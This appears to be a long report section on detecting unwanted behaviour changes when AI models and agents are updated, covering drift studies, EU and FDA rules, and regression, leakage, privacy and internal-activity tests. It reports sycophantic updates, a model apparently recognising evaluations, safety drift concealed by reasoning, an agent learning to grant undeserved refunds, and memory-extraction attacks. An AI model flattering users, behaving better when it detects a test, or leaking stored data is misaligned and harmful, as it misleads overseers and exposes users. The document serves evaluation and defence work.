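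The result on prime numbers caused the most controversy. All 500 test numbers in the first version of the study were prime. Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* reported that GPT-4's accuracy on them had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that the test could not distinguish skill from a habit of saying "prime". When they tried 500 numbers that were not prime, the June version was more accurate, because the March version almost always guessed that a number was prime and the June version almost always guessed that it was not.

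They concluded that the model's behaviour had changed but that nobody had shown a loss of capability. A model's capability is what it can do with a suitable prompt, while its behaviour is what it does with a particular prompt. Training on preferred responses can change behaviour greatly while leaving most capabilities intact.

Chen, Zaharia and Zou then added 500 non-prime numbers, which produced the figures of 84.0% and 51.1% in the table. This does not fully answer the objection. A model that called every number prime would score only 50%, but one that called a number prime unless it ended in 5 or an even digit would score about 84%, because about two thirds of the non-prime numbers in the range they used, 1,000 to 20,000, have those endings. The March version may have done more than check the last digit, but its score does not show that it could. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers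 with small factors to prevent this shortcut.

The second mathematics task gives better evidence of what changed. The models had to count the happy numbers in a short range. A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of the squares of its digits eventually gives 1, as it does for 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). With a prompt to reason step by step, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 83.6% in the earlier version to 35.2% in the June version. Without that instruction, the two versions scored 27.0% and 32.0%. The average answer to the step-by-step prompt also shrank from over 2,000 characters to 10. The June version evidently no longer wrote out its reasoning when told to do so, and this accounts for most of the fall in accuracy.

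Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore right that the study does not show a loss of underlying ability. But they acknowledge that a change in behaviour can disrupt users' work just as badly, because users have to find new prompts to get the results they had before.

The changes were also too large to be random variation. When the researchers gave the opinion survey twice to each version of GPT-3.5, 2.8% of answers changed for the March version and 7.0% for the June version. Between the two versions, 27% of answers changed.

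GPT-4's accuracy on the medical questions fell by only 4.2 percentage points between versions, but its answers to 12.2% of them changed. Between 4.2% and 8.2% of the questions must have been negative flips, which the old version got right and the new one got wrong, so the drop in accuracy may understate how many answers got worse. A doctor who had checked the old version's answers on a subject could not assume that the new version would give the same ones.

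Identifying which changes were side effects is harder, because that depends on what OpenAI was trying to improve. The refusals to give opinions were probably deliberate, while the formatting marks may have been accidental. The software developer Simon Willison argued in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* that the lack of release notes might be the biggest problem. He doubted that GPT-4 had become weaker, but asked how anyone could build dependable software on a system that changed without documentation.

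One result resembles the conflict between safety and transparency. GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions in June, but it also stopped giving a paragraph of reasons when it refused and said only that it could not help. A model can refuse a request and explain why, so the loss of explanation was probably avoidable. More recently, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stated that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol, although Astra did better on tests of alignment. Because these are separate models, the comparison cannot show that one change caused the other.

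### Testing newer models from outside

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *Test Before You Deploy*, examined whether businesses that use a language model could catch harmful changes themselves. They gave 25 fixed coding prompts to seven Claude models, from Haiku 3.5 to Opus 4.6. They entered the prompts by hand on Claude's website and ran each three to five times.

The models' code for database queries and logins was consistent, but their structured output, such as text formatted for another program to read, varied more. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 failed tasks that involved processing a list, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its results in extra data. Haiku 3.5 produced a file from incomplete information, whereas three newer models returned an empty one and cited security concerns. A business might prefer the newer models' caution, but its software would still have to handle an empty file.

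These results show that an average score can hide failures on one kind of task. They provide little evidence about self-adjustment, because most of the comparisons are between models of different sizes and generations. The test was also small, and Chishti and colleagues say that some prompts passed on one run and failed on another without any known change to the model.

That makes their one apparent case of an overnight change hard to assess. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed every test one day but failed a test for safe text handling the next. If the model passed 80% of the time, it would pass one day and fail the next 16% of the time without changing. With 25 such prompts, a tester should expect about four false alarms. Even a real change might not involve the model's weights. Chishti and colleagues cite Anthropic's report of three bugs that affected Sonnet 4 in 2025, including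 one that misrouted up to 16% of requests.

*Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms* (2026) provides stronger evidence of an unannounced change. For 29 days, its researchers asked Claude's chat service to judge the same political actions and proposals and to state its knowledge cutoff date. Sonnet 5 gave one date on 6 days and another on the other 23. A model's statements about itself are unreliable, but Sonnet 5's comments were also about 16% longer on days when it gave one date than on days when it gave the other. Fewer than one in 10,000 of the 475,020 ways to choose 6 days out of 29 would produce a difference this large.

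The researchers infer that on some days the service used a different model or configuration under the same name. The service's scores of the political actions hardly changed, so for many users the switch would have done no harm. But users who wanted to know about it could find out only by asking the model about itself.

Some unannounced changes affect safety. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) tested GPT-4o and GPT-5 in mid-August and again in early October, and found that their behaviour had changed dramatically under the same names. It concludes that safety testing is "practically for naught" if a company can deploy something different the next day. This is too pessimistic, because companies can offer dated versions that stay fixed, as OpenAI did with the two versions of GPT-4 that Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared, and a test of a fixed version remains valid for as long as people use it. The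 objection is much stronger for chat services, whose users usually can't choose a dated version.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) points out that several studies of this kind, including the one on ChatGPT, don't state the smallest change they could have detected. When such a study finds no change in a property, the reader can't tell whether the property stayed the same or the test was too weak.

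### Update opacity

Even people who know that a system has changed may not understand how the change affects them. In *Update Opacity*, Ferrario and Hatherley (2026) use the title term for cases where users cannot say why a new version answers the same question differently from the old one. They argue that the main harm is to justified reliance. People learn through experience when to trust a system, and that experience may no longer apply after an update.

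Suppose a nurse has learned that a hospital's warning system often gives false alarms for patients under 40. An update makes these alarms accurate but causes more false alarms for older patients. Overall accuracy has improved, but the nurse may now ignore a real emergency in a young patient, because ignoring these alarms worked well for years and nothing on the screen has changed.

Ferrario and Hatherley distinguish three causes, each of which needs a different solution:

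- The developer never recorded the information. Better logs and stored copies of old versions would help.
- The information exists, but the user cannot get it in time. It may be in a technical document that a doctor has no chance to read during an emergency.
- The user has the information but can't use it. A doctor learns nothing helpful from a notice that overnight retraining has adjusted the model's weights.

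Telling users about every change would make matters worse. Composer's users would receive about 1,750 notices a year, one for each update every five hours, and would soon stop reading them. Ferrario and Hatherley also reject stopping updates altogether, because a system that never changes becomes less accurate as its surroundings change.

They propose that developers list the properties that matter for a system's use, decide how to measure each one, and track the measurements over time. Users would get a notice when a change is large enough to affect how they should rely on the system. The threshold can differ between people. An engineer might want to know about a one-point change in accuracy, while the nurse only needs to know that alarms for young patients have become more reliable.

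This is a sensible compromise, but it has two difficulties. If developers compare each version only with the one before it, users might never hear about gradual drift. Developers should instead compare each new version with the one the user was last notified about. The second difficulty, measuring the right properties, is harder. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, so no threshold would have warned users about the April update.

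### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act places its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*, the duties in that article apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I, which include medical devices. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, replaced earlier dates with these.

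The European Commission's *Article 15* requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning after release to eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk of feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. For example, if a recruitment system wrongly ranks older applicants low, the company using it will hire few of them. If the system then learns from the records of successful employees, those records will include few older people, and the system may rank older applicants even lower. The article also requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to remain consistent throughout a high-risk system's life.

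A second set of rules covers updates in general. Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. The European Commission's *Article 43* requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Ferrario and Hatherley explain that a change is substantial if it alters the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and it affects compliance.

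A change to a system that continues to learn, or to its performance, is not a substantial modification if the provider determined it in advance and described it in the technical documents. The European Commission's *Recital 128* adds that the provider must also have assessed the change at that time. The Digital Omnibus also amended Article 43, but the Commission's published text does not yet include the new wording.

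In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a similar method for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. The manufacturer lists the changes it expects to make and describes how it will make and check them while keeping the device safe and effective. It also monitors the device's performance in real use. Once the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make these changes without applying each time. For example, the plan for an X-ray program might allow retraining on images from new hospitals, as long as the new version detects at least as many fractures as the old one on a fixed set of test images.

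### Do the rules require tests for side effects?

The AI Act only partly requires providers to check updates for unintended effects. To know whether an unplanned update affects compliance, the provider has to consider every property the Act requires, including those the update was not meant to change. For high-risk systems, these include accuracy, data governance, human oversight and transparency. But the provisions on modification do not prescribe tests to repeat after each update, and a property the Act does not mention may go unchecked.

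The exemption for planned changes could leave a large or small gap, depending on how courts and regulators read it. Suppose a provider plans monthly retraining to improve a recruitment system's accuracy, and one retraining unexpectedly makes it less accurate for women. The exemption covers changes to "the high-risk AI system and its performance", so the natural reading is that it does not cover this unforeseen loss. If planning the retraining were enough, however, a broad enough plan could exempt almost anything. Under either reading, someone has to measure accuracy for women before anyone can apply the rule.

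*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, gives similar examples. CERRE notes that a company can influence how often it needs a new assessment by deciding how broadly to define the first one. It also asks whether routine retraining is a substantial modification if it slightly shifts performance between demographic groups. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on such questions.

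One of CERRE's examples shows how updating one system can affect another. A hospital uses one program to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another to watch for signs of deterioration afterwards. The second program sets off alarms more readily for patients whom the first has labelled high-risk. An update to the first program improves its accuracy for elderly patients and follows a plan declared in advance, so it is probably not a substantial modification. But the update also slightly changes what the risk scores mean, so the second program may miss patients who are getting worse, even though nobody has altered it. Each provider could comply with its own plan while the hospital as a whole became less safe.

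According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after release, partly to deal with risks from continued learning, and to report serious incidents. Monitoring can reveal side effects that nobody predicted, but it works best for harms that people can see. A patient who becomes ill after a missed alarm appears in the records, but a rejected job applicant may never learn that a better version of the system would have chosen them.

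The FDA's plans come closer to requiring tests for side effects, because the manufacturer has to show that the whole device remains safe and effective. If retraining made the X-ray program better at finding fractures but worse at finding tumours, it would fail this standard if finding tumours was part of its purpose. The FDA's guidance of December 2024 also recommends an impact assessment that compares the modified device with the original and covers the combined effect of all the planned changes. This guidance is not binding, and properties that do not affect safety or effectiveness, such as how clear the program's explanations are, might still get little attention.

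Both approaches require a provider to predict how its system will change. This is practical for scheduled retraining, but much less so for an agent that writes its own tools or workflow rules, because nobody knows in advance what it will write. A provider could instead set limits, such as forbidding the agent to save any tool that handles patients' records.

General-purpose chatbots fit these rules even less well. They have no single intended purpose, and CERRE notes that they usually have no initial conformity assessment to compare a later version against. The AI Act has separate obligations for the models behind them, but an update like the one to GPT-4o would not have required a new conformity assessment under Article 43, even if the article had already applied. CERRE adds that the Act is poorly suited to agents that take on high-risk tasks no one decided to use them for.

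## Tests that compare a system before and after an update

The most direct way to find out what an update did is to run the baseline version and the new version on the same cases, so that neither scores higher just because its cases were easier. The cases have to cover every property that matters, including those the update was not meant to change.

An average score can rise even when an update makes some answers worse. Suppose a help-desk assistant answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly before an update and 820 afterwards. The update may have corrected 20 wrong answers and changed nothing else, or it may have corrected 60 and made 40 right answers wrong. In the second case, the assistant is now worse for every customer who asks one of those 40 questions.

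### Negative flips and the change statistic

The 40 answers that went from right to wrong are negative flips. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) defines the negative flip rate as the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong. Here the rate is 40 out of 800, or 5%.

To count negative flips, a tester has to know the right answers. Another statistic only requires comparing the two versions' outcomes:

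D = Pr[g_old(x) ≠ g_new(x)]

Here x is a request drawn from the system's normal use, and g_old(x) and g_new(x) are the outcomes the old and new versions choose. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026) proposes the statistic D for outcomes such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or authorising an action. If D is 3%, the versions choose different outcomes for 3% of requests, and a person can look at those requests first.

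D does not show whether a change was for the better. Abbas and colleagues point out that it also misses changes in an answer's content when the type of outcome stays the same. An assistant that used to state the refund policy correctly and now states it wrongly is counted as having "answered" both times. D also gives every request equal weight. If one request in 10,000 is to delete an account, and the new version does so without checking who is asking, D rises by only 0.01 percentage points.

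D can also be above zero when nothing has changed, because many models vary their answers from one run to the next. A tester should therefore run the baseline twice and measure how often its answers differ between the two runs. If they differ on 2% of requests, a D of 2.5% between versions is little evidence of a change.

### Sample size, false alarms and slow losses

Suppose a model misbehaves in 0.4% of cases, and an update raises this to 0.9%. Testers commonly aim for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real change of the given size, and a 5% level, meaning a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed. Each version then needs about this many cases:

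n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance level and power. With p₁ = 0.004 and p₂ = 0.009, n is about 4,050. In that many cases, the old version would misbehave about 16 times and the new one about 36 times. With only 500 cases, the expected counts would be 2 and 4.5, a difference that chance could easily produce.

The formula assumes independent cases. Six rewordings of one question do not count as six cases, because a model that answers one badly will probably answer the others badly too. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Jerry Kaplan of Stanford University found that such overlap multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. A threefold increase would raise the requirement to about 12,000 cases. But the formula also treats the two versions' results as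 unrelated, so it may overstate the requirement if both versions tend to fail on the same cases.

Testing many properties makes false alarms more likely. Suppose an update changed none of 20 properties, and a developer runs an independent test of each at the 5% significance level. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Investigating false alarms wastes time, and a developer who gets used to them may ignore a real one.

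Testing each property at a significance level of 0.25% brings the overall chance of a false alarm back to about 5%, but detecting the rise from 0.4% to 0.9% would then take about 7,700 cases per version. Retesting only the properties that raised an alarm, using new cases, would take fewer. An unchanged property would fail both tests only 0.25% of the time. However, if each test has an 80% chance of detecting a real change, requiring both tests to raise an alarm would miss it 36% of the time. For a property such as leaking medical records, it is probably better to investigate the first alarm.

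Tests that compare each version only with its predecessor can miss slow losses. If a system's refusal rate falls by half a percentage point per update, it never exceeds a limit of one point per update, but after 20 updates the rate has fallen by ten points. A limit of two points below the original baseline would block the fifth update.

Comparison with the baseline also makes the loss easier to detect. By the formula above, distinguishing a 98% refusal rate from 97.5% takes about 13,800 cases per version, while distinguishing 98% from 88% takes about 100. A developer who can't run enough cases to detect each small drop can still detect the total drop once several have accumulated.

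### An instrument for measuring drift

Kaplan built a test of this kind and measured how small a change it could detect. It covers three tendencies. The first part, which he calls the self-interest test, uses thirty questions, each in six wordings, to check whether a model declines resources or powers its task does not require. Another thirty questions check whether the model accepts being stopped or modified, and 35 harmful requests check whether it refuses them. Another language model classifies the replies.

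He first checked the instrument on unchanged models. Each of 40 model versions answered the self-interest questions twice, and two showed a false difference, matching the 5% expected by chance. The self-interest test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B, an open model that can reason before it answers. The smallest detectable change was about 6.5 to 11 points for the same model with reasoning switched off and for the open model Llama 3.1 8B. The harmful-request test was less precise, and its smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

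Kaplan then deliberately caused drift. He trained copies of each model on 6,000 answers to medical questions, varying the share that were subtly harmful. He compared these copies with one trained only on correct answers, so that any difference came from the harmful content and not from the training itself. The table shows how much Qwen's share of acceptable answers on the self-interest test fell.

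| Harmful share of the training answers | Fall with reasoning on | Fall with reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.0 points | 4.7 points |
| 50% | 0.9 points | 15.0 points |
| 75% | 1.2 points | 30.4 points |
| 90% | 8.7 points | 36.1 points |
| 100% | 12.1 points | 42.9 points |

The model trained on 75% harmful answers seemed unharmed with reasoning on, but the same weights gave far fewer acceptable answers with it off. Even a short stretch of reasoning hid most of the change. In a separate run with 75% harmful answers, the share of acceptable answers fell by 20.9 points without reasoning and by 4.7 points after at most 256 tokens of it.

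The model's reasoning was acceptable about as often as its answers, so it did not seem to be plotting in its reasoning and then giving a respectable answer. Kaplan suggests that the training examples, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning. Reasoning may also give its original safety training more influence. Whatever the cause, a company that tests a model with reasoning on and later switches reasoning off to save money is using a version it has not tested.

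A developer deciding whether to release an update has to know its whole effect, including damage from the harmless part of the data. This requires comparing the updated model with the original as well as with the copy trained on correct answers. Training on correct medical answers alone lowered refusals of harmful requests by 19 points for Llama and by 31 points for Qwen with reasoning off, though these figures are tentative because Kaplan had not planned the comparisons.

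In another experiment, Kaplan placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's prompt, as if the model had written the answers earlier. This did not detectably change Qwen's answers to the self-interest questions. The result seems to conflict with Zhao and colleagues' finding that lessons in an agent's prompt made the agent less safe. However, Kaplan ran this test only with reasoning turned on, and reasoning had hidden drift in the other experiments. His examples were also conversations, not lessons about how to complete tasks.

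The instrument detected drift that Kaplan had deliberately caused in two small models. Most of the training mixtures were used in only one training run. The results with reasoning on compare models that ran on different servers, which could shift a reading by up to about 3 points. That is far too little to explain the 29-point gap between the two settings, but small differences in the "reasoning on" column have no clear meaning.

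### Predicting which answers will get worse

A test on fixed cases can't cover every request users will make, so Sheng and Lu looked for a signal to identify likely negative flips while the system is running. They studied five updates within families of open models, such as the change from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1, on six sets of multiple-choice, mathematics and programming problems. The models' developers made all these changes, so the study concerns replacement by a successor, not self-adjustment.

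Some of the signals come from one model, such as its confidence in its answer. Others compare the two models, for example by measuring how much more probable the new model's answer is under the new model than under the old one. Each signal's score is the chance that it ranks a random negative flip as riskier than a random case that did not flip, so guessing would score 0.5.

No signal was best on every type of task. The new model's confidence worked best on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. Signals that compare the two versions added information most often on harder mathematics and programming, where a single mistake may make a fluent, confident answer wrong. Combining several of these signals rarely helped.

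These results also depended on knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly. On one large multiple-choice set, the new model's confidence predicted flips with a score of 0.82 to 0.85 among those questions, but only 0.59 to 0.63 among all questions. This is probably because low confidence often means both versions are wrong, so there is no flip to predict. A company with live requests and no answer key has to predict flips among all requests, which is harder.

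Sheng and Lu then tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. This repairs negative flips but also loses the new model's improvements on those requests. In one of the three examples they highlight, a signal comparing the two versions identified 29.4% of the flips on a set of programming problems. Overall accuracy rose by 1.8 points, or only about three of the set's 164 problems. The other two examples brought no clear gain. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a company would have to test its chosen signal on new data before relying on it.

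Testers also can't find most negative flips by focusing on questions that were hard for the old model. The old model's low confidence predicted flips fairly well on multiple-choice questions, but on one programming set it scored between 0.44 and 0.64. Some of the answers that got worse were ones the old model had given with high confidence.

### Declared limits on change

A useful update is supposed to change some outcomes, so a developer cannot simply require D to be close to zero. Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, separate the intended changes from the rest. Before training, the developer declares which kinds of request the update may affect and publishes a digital fingerprint of the declaration, so that nobody can redraw the limits later. Every changed decision outside the declared area counts as leakage, even if the new decision is better. D then has two parts:

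D = m × D_inside + (1 − m) × D_outside

Here m is the share of requests inside the declared area, and D_outside is the leakage. For example, one update had a declared area covering 8.9% of requests and changed 23.7% of the decisions there. Those changes alone make D 2.1%, so the update would exceed a 2% limit on D even if no decisions changed outside the area.

Measuring leakage requires only the two versions' decisions on a sample of real requests, not the correct answers. The EU's AI Act and the FDA allow planned changes that the developer has described in advance, and Usama and Qadir's test could show whether an update stayed within that description.

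Usama and Qadir trained models to improve on medical or legal questions, or to follow a new rule for sorting news. They then compared the models' decisions before and after each update on a broad pool of multiple-choice and classification questions. For questions outside the area an update was meant to change, the table shows the share of decisions that changed.

| Model and update | Ordinary training | With anchoring |
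|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 3.3% |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 2.2% |
| Qwen, news rule | 21.8% | 1.6% |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 5.2% |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 3.1% |
| Llama, news rule | 30.5% | 2.7% |

Average accuracy is a poor check on an update because gains and losses can cancel out. After Qwen's medical update, 7.7% of its decisions outside medicine switched between right and wrong, but accuracy on them rose by only 1.1 points.

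The news rule was to file science and technology stories under business. In the training data, this always meant choosing option C instead of option D. The models partly learned to prefer the letter C, and over 80% of their changed decisions on unrelated questions were switches to C. Shuffling the options during training reduced Qwen's leakage from 21.8% to 7.9%.

Anchoring reduced it much further. While the model trains on the new task, anchoring penalises it if its answer probabilities on a separate set of ordinary questions differ from the old version's. With a suitable penalty, all six updates in the table could be certified at a limit of 5% after 200 to 1,750 sampled decisions, whereas none could with ordinary training. The news rule kept its full effect, but Qwen lost part of its small gain on medical questions.

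A certificate covers the average over all requests outside the declared area, so it can miss a failure concentrated in a small group of them. An update that taught models 400 altered facts changed only 5.3% of Qwen's decisions outside the update's declared area, but changed about 90% of the answers about closely related facts. Developers should therefore test especially important groups of requests separately.

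The method also works only for outputs that are easy to compare, such as a choice between options. In open-ended chat, processing the requests in different batches changed the substance of 21% of Qwen's replies and 11% of Llama's, even though neither model had been updated. The method could not certify any update on such conversations, because the limit would have to be lower than this variation.

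Before saving a new lesson, a self-adjusting agent could also declare limits, for instance by stating which tasks the lesson applies to. The harmless web-browsing lessons in Zhao and colleagues' experiments would have failed a test against such limits, since they also changed how the agents responded to harmful requests. But the agent should not be able to set its own limits, because it could make them so broad that nothing would count as leakage.

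Usama and Qadir prove that total leakage over a series of updates is at most the sum of the leakage from each one. After four successive updates with ordinary training, Qwen's decisions differed from the original model's on 19.0% of requests outside all the declared areas, compared with 4.3% with anchoring. For the anchored model, adding up the four certified limits guaranteed only that the figure was below 12.0%. Comparing it directly with the original model guaranteed a tighter limit of 5.2%, and this kind of comparison also catches slow losses.

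### Checking results while a test is running

Developers would like to stop a test as soon as the evidence is good enough, but ordinary statistical tests require the number of cases to be fixed in advance. If a developer checks the results repeatedly, a lucky run will sometimes make a bad update look good briefly. Usama and Qadir simulated updates that changed exactly 2% of decisions, the threshold they were trying to rule out. When they recalculated an ordinary test after every five cases, it wrongly certified 33% of these updates, although it was supposed to be wrong at most 5% of the time.

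One sequential test works like a bet against the claim that the update changes at least 2% of decisions. The test keeps a score that starts at 1. It multiplies the score by 0.99/0.98 (about 1.01) for each unchanged decision and by 0.5 for each changed one. The developer certifies the update if the score reaches 20.

If the update really changes 2% of decisions, the score is expected to stay level, since

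(0.98 × 0.99/0.98) + (0.02 × 0.5) = 0.99 + 0.01 = 1

If it changes more than 2%, the score is expected to fall. A theorem by the mathematician Jean Ville implies that a score of this kind, which starts at 1 and is not expected to rise, has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20. This limit holds over the whole test, so the developer can check the score after every case.

This version certifies an update after 296 cases if no decisions change. Each changed decision halves the score, and it takes about 68 more unchanged decisions to offset that. Usama and Qadir average several such bets, which reduces the minimum to 172 cases. In their simulation, this test wrongly certified 3.3% of the updates that were exactly at the limit.

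The test cases must be a random sample of real requests that were not used to train or choose the update. Both versions must also stay fixed during the test. If an agent saves a new memory halfway through, it becomes a different system, and the score no longer describes either version.

A long series of updates needs a further correction, because a 5% risk at each one adds up. Usama and Qadir divide the risk so that it totals 5% however many updates follow, with about 3% for the first update and about 0.03% for the tenth. Certifying the tenth update still requires a minimum of only about 400 cases, compared with 149 for a single test at 5%.

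### Privacy tests

An update can expose private data without changing any ordinary answer, so a before-and-after test should include attacks. One method is to plant invented records in the training data. Suppose a tester adds the sentence "The locker code is 482913", with the code chosen at random. After the update, the tester compares the probability the model gives to that code with the probabilities it gives to 999 other random codes. If the model has not memorised the sentence, the planted code has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking first.

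The baseline version should show no preference for the planted code. If the new version ranks it first, the system almost certainly memorised it during the update. Planting some codes once and others ten times shows how much repetition memorisation takes. Real records may be easier or harder to memorise than invented codes.

Membership inference tests whether an attacker can tell that a real record was in the training data. The tester runs the same attack on both versions, using records from the new training data and similar records that were left out. If the attack succeeds only against the new version, the update has made those records detectable. A failed attack is only weak evidence of privacy, since another attack might work.

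The tester should give the attacker everything a real one could get, including explanations and saved answers from the old version. The test also needs many outsiders. To measure how many members an attack finds while wrongly labeling one outsider in 1,000 as a member, the tester would have only one mistake to rely on with 1,000 outsiders, but about ten with 10,000.

To check whether an agent's memory leaks between customers, the tester can store an invented detail under one customer's account and try to obtain it from another. Abbas and colleagues cite research in which attackers extracted private information from agents' memories using only ordinary access. They recommend reporting how often such attacks succeed and checking that deleted memories cannot be retrieved. If 100 independent attempts all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 3%.

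### Comparing internal activity

Instead of comparing answers, a tester with access to a model's weights can compare the numbers it calculates internally. Persona vectors, a method that researchers including some at Anthropic published in 2025, do this for traits such as sycophancy. The researchers record a model's internal activity while it gives responses that show the trait and responses that do not. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, v. If h_old and h_new are the average activity of the two versions on the same prompts, the movement along that direction is

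shift = (h_new − h_old) · v / ‖v‖

A large positive shift suggests that the update has made the model more inclined to show the trait.

Kaplan applied a related method to his medical models and detected the drift that reasoning had concealed. On a measure of power-seeking, the Qwen model trained on 25% harmful answers had moved 20% as far as the one trained only on harmful answers, and the model trained on 75% had moved 71% as far. These measurements tracked the models' behaviour with reasoning turned off.

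However, the method was much better at detecting that a model had changed than that it had become worse. Training on correct answers alone shifted the power-seeking measure about twice as far as the further shift caused by adding harmful answers, but the model trained only on correct answers did not become less acceptable on the self-interest test. Two models trained on the same data from different random starting points differed by up to about 20% of the full shift on some traits. A developer whose only evidence was a large shift after one update could easily raise a false alarm.

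Kaplan used a method that its creators tested on three kinds of training data they had not used to build it. It distinguished harmful from harmless training almost perfectly. It detected drift at about the same point in training as tests of the model's answers did, so in that experiment it confirmed the problem but gave no earlier warning. The method is most useful where answers may be misleading, as with a model that reasons before answering.

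Comparing a system's internal activity before and after an update requires access that customers of commercial models do not have. The comparison also has to include the agent's memory. If an agent's weights are fixed and only its stored lessons have changed, its internal activity will be the same in both versions unless the tester puts the lessons in the prompt.

### Unlisted properties, judges and models that recognise tests

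A test cannot detect a decline in a property that its questions do not cover. OpenAI released a flattering version of GPT-4o partly because it had no release test for flattery. An overall score can also hide a change in a property the test does cover. In Kaplan's first trial, a harmful update had no detectable effect on the combined score for seven tendencies, although the self-interest score fell by about 18 points.

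Reading a random sample of the answers that changed can reveal some problems that nobody thought to test for. If 3% of the changed answers contain some new fault, a sample of 100 has a 95% chance of including at least one. The reader still has to recognise it as a fault, though. A single flattering answer may just look friendly, and the pattern may become clear only after dozens.

Judges make mistakes as well. Errors that stay the same before and after an update can't create a false difference, but they do make a real one look smaller:

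measured change = true change × (share of bad answers caught − share of good answers wrongly flagged)

Kaplan's judge caught only 77% of known harmful medical answers and flagged none of the correct ones. If the true rate of harmful answers rose from 10% to 30%, the measured rate would therefore rise from 7.7% to 23.1%. Even a perfectly consistent judge can make a serious decline look acceptable if it misses too many harmful answers.

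When a judge labels the same reply inconsistently, it mainly makes the measurements less precise. This mattered little in Kaplan's tests, where the judge gave the same label 98.5% of the time when it classified the same replies again. Most of the variation came from the models themselves, so more questions would have improved the measurements more than a better judge would.

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it does with real users. Kaplan's questions averaged 6 on a 7-point scale of how much they looked like a test, but drift was no smaller on the questions that looked most like tests. This is reassuring about accidental drift, though it provides little evidence about a model that deliberately hides its behaviour. An outside evaluator has already declined to give an assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model seemed to recognise the evaluation.

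An update could also make a model better at recognising tests, which would raise its scores even if its behaviour with users stayed the same. Developers can reduce this risk by running the new version on copies of real requests without showing users its answers. This works for questions with written answers, but it is harder for an agent that sends messages or moves money. Each of the agent's steps depends on the result of the previous one, so those results have to be simulated, and the simulation may reveal that it is a test.

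### After a failed test

When an update fails a test, developers usually restore the last version that passed. They have to return the agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow to the same point in time. If they restore only the memory, a workflow rule that the agent wrote after that point may still refer to deleted lessons or cause the behaviour they wanted to remove.

A developer who wants to keep the update's benefits can try to repair the updated model. Seth and colleagues recommend measuring how far the model's average refusal rate has fallen across seven sets of harmful requests, repairing the model, and then running the same tests again. They separately count refusals of harmless requests that sound alarming, to catch a repair that makes the model refuse everything.

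Deleting a harmful memory may not repair the agent, because the agent may already have used that memory to create other memories, rules or tools. For example, the customer-service agent that learned from a well-rated refund might summarise that case and several others as "refunds satisfy customers", turn the summary into a workflow rule and write a script that offers refunds automatically. If the developer deletes the original case, the summary, the rule and the script all remain.

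Chen and colleagues observe that one successful attack route is enough to show that an agent is vulnerable, but to show that it has recovered, a tester has to check every place where the harmful influence could become active again. They found little research on repairing items derived from a bad memory.

Developers can prepare for this by having the system record the sources of each memory, rule and tool. In the refund example, they could follow the record from the deleted case to the script without having to discard everything along the way. If the summary drew on ten cases and only one was bad, the agent could write a new summary from the other nine. Facts the model has absorbed into its weights have no such record, so developers would have to retrain it from a version that predates the bad data.

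Abbas and colleagues suggest keeping new information in memory at first and moving it into the weights only once it has proved stable. Mistakes then stay easy to delete for longer, but the agent learns more slowly and the memory still needs protection against leaks.

Even restoring the whole agent does not undo what it did in the meantime. The company has already paid the refunds, and other agents may have copied the rule. The restored agent could also relearn the rule. A developer should therefore let it resume learning in a controlled setting, with some customers who reward undeserved refunds, and then repeat the test it failed.
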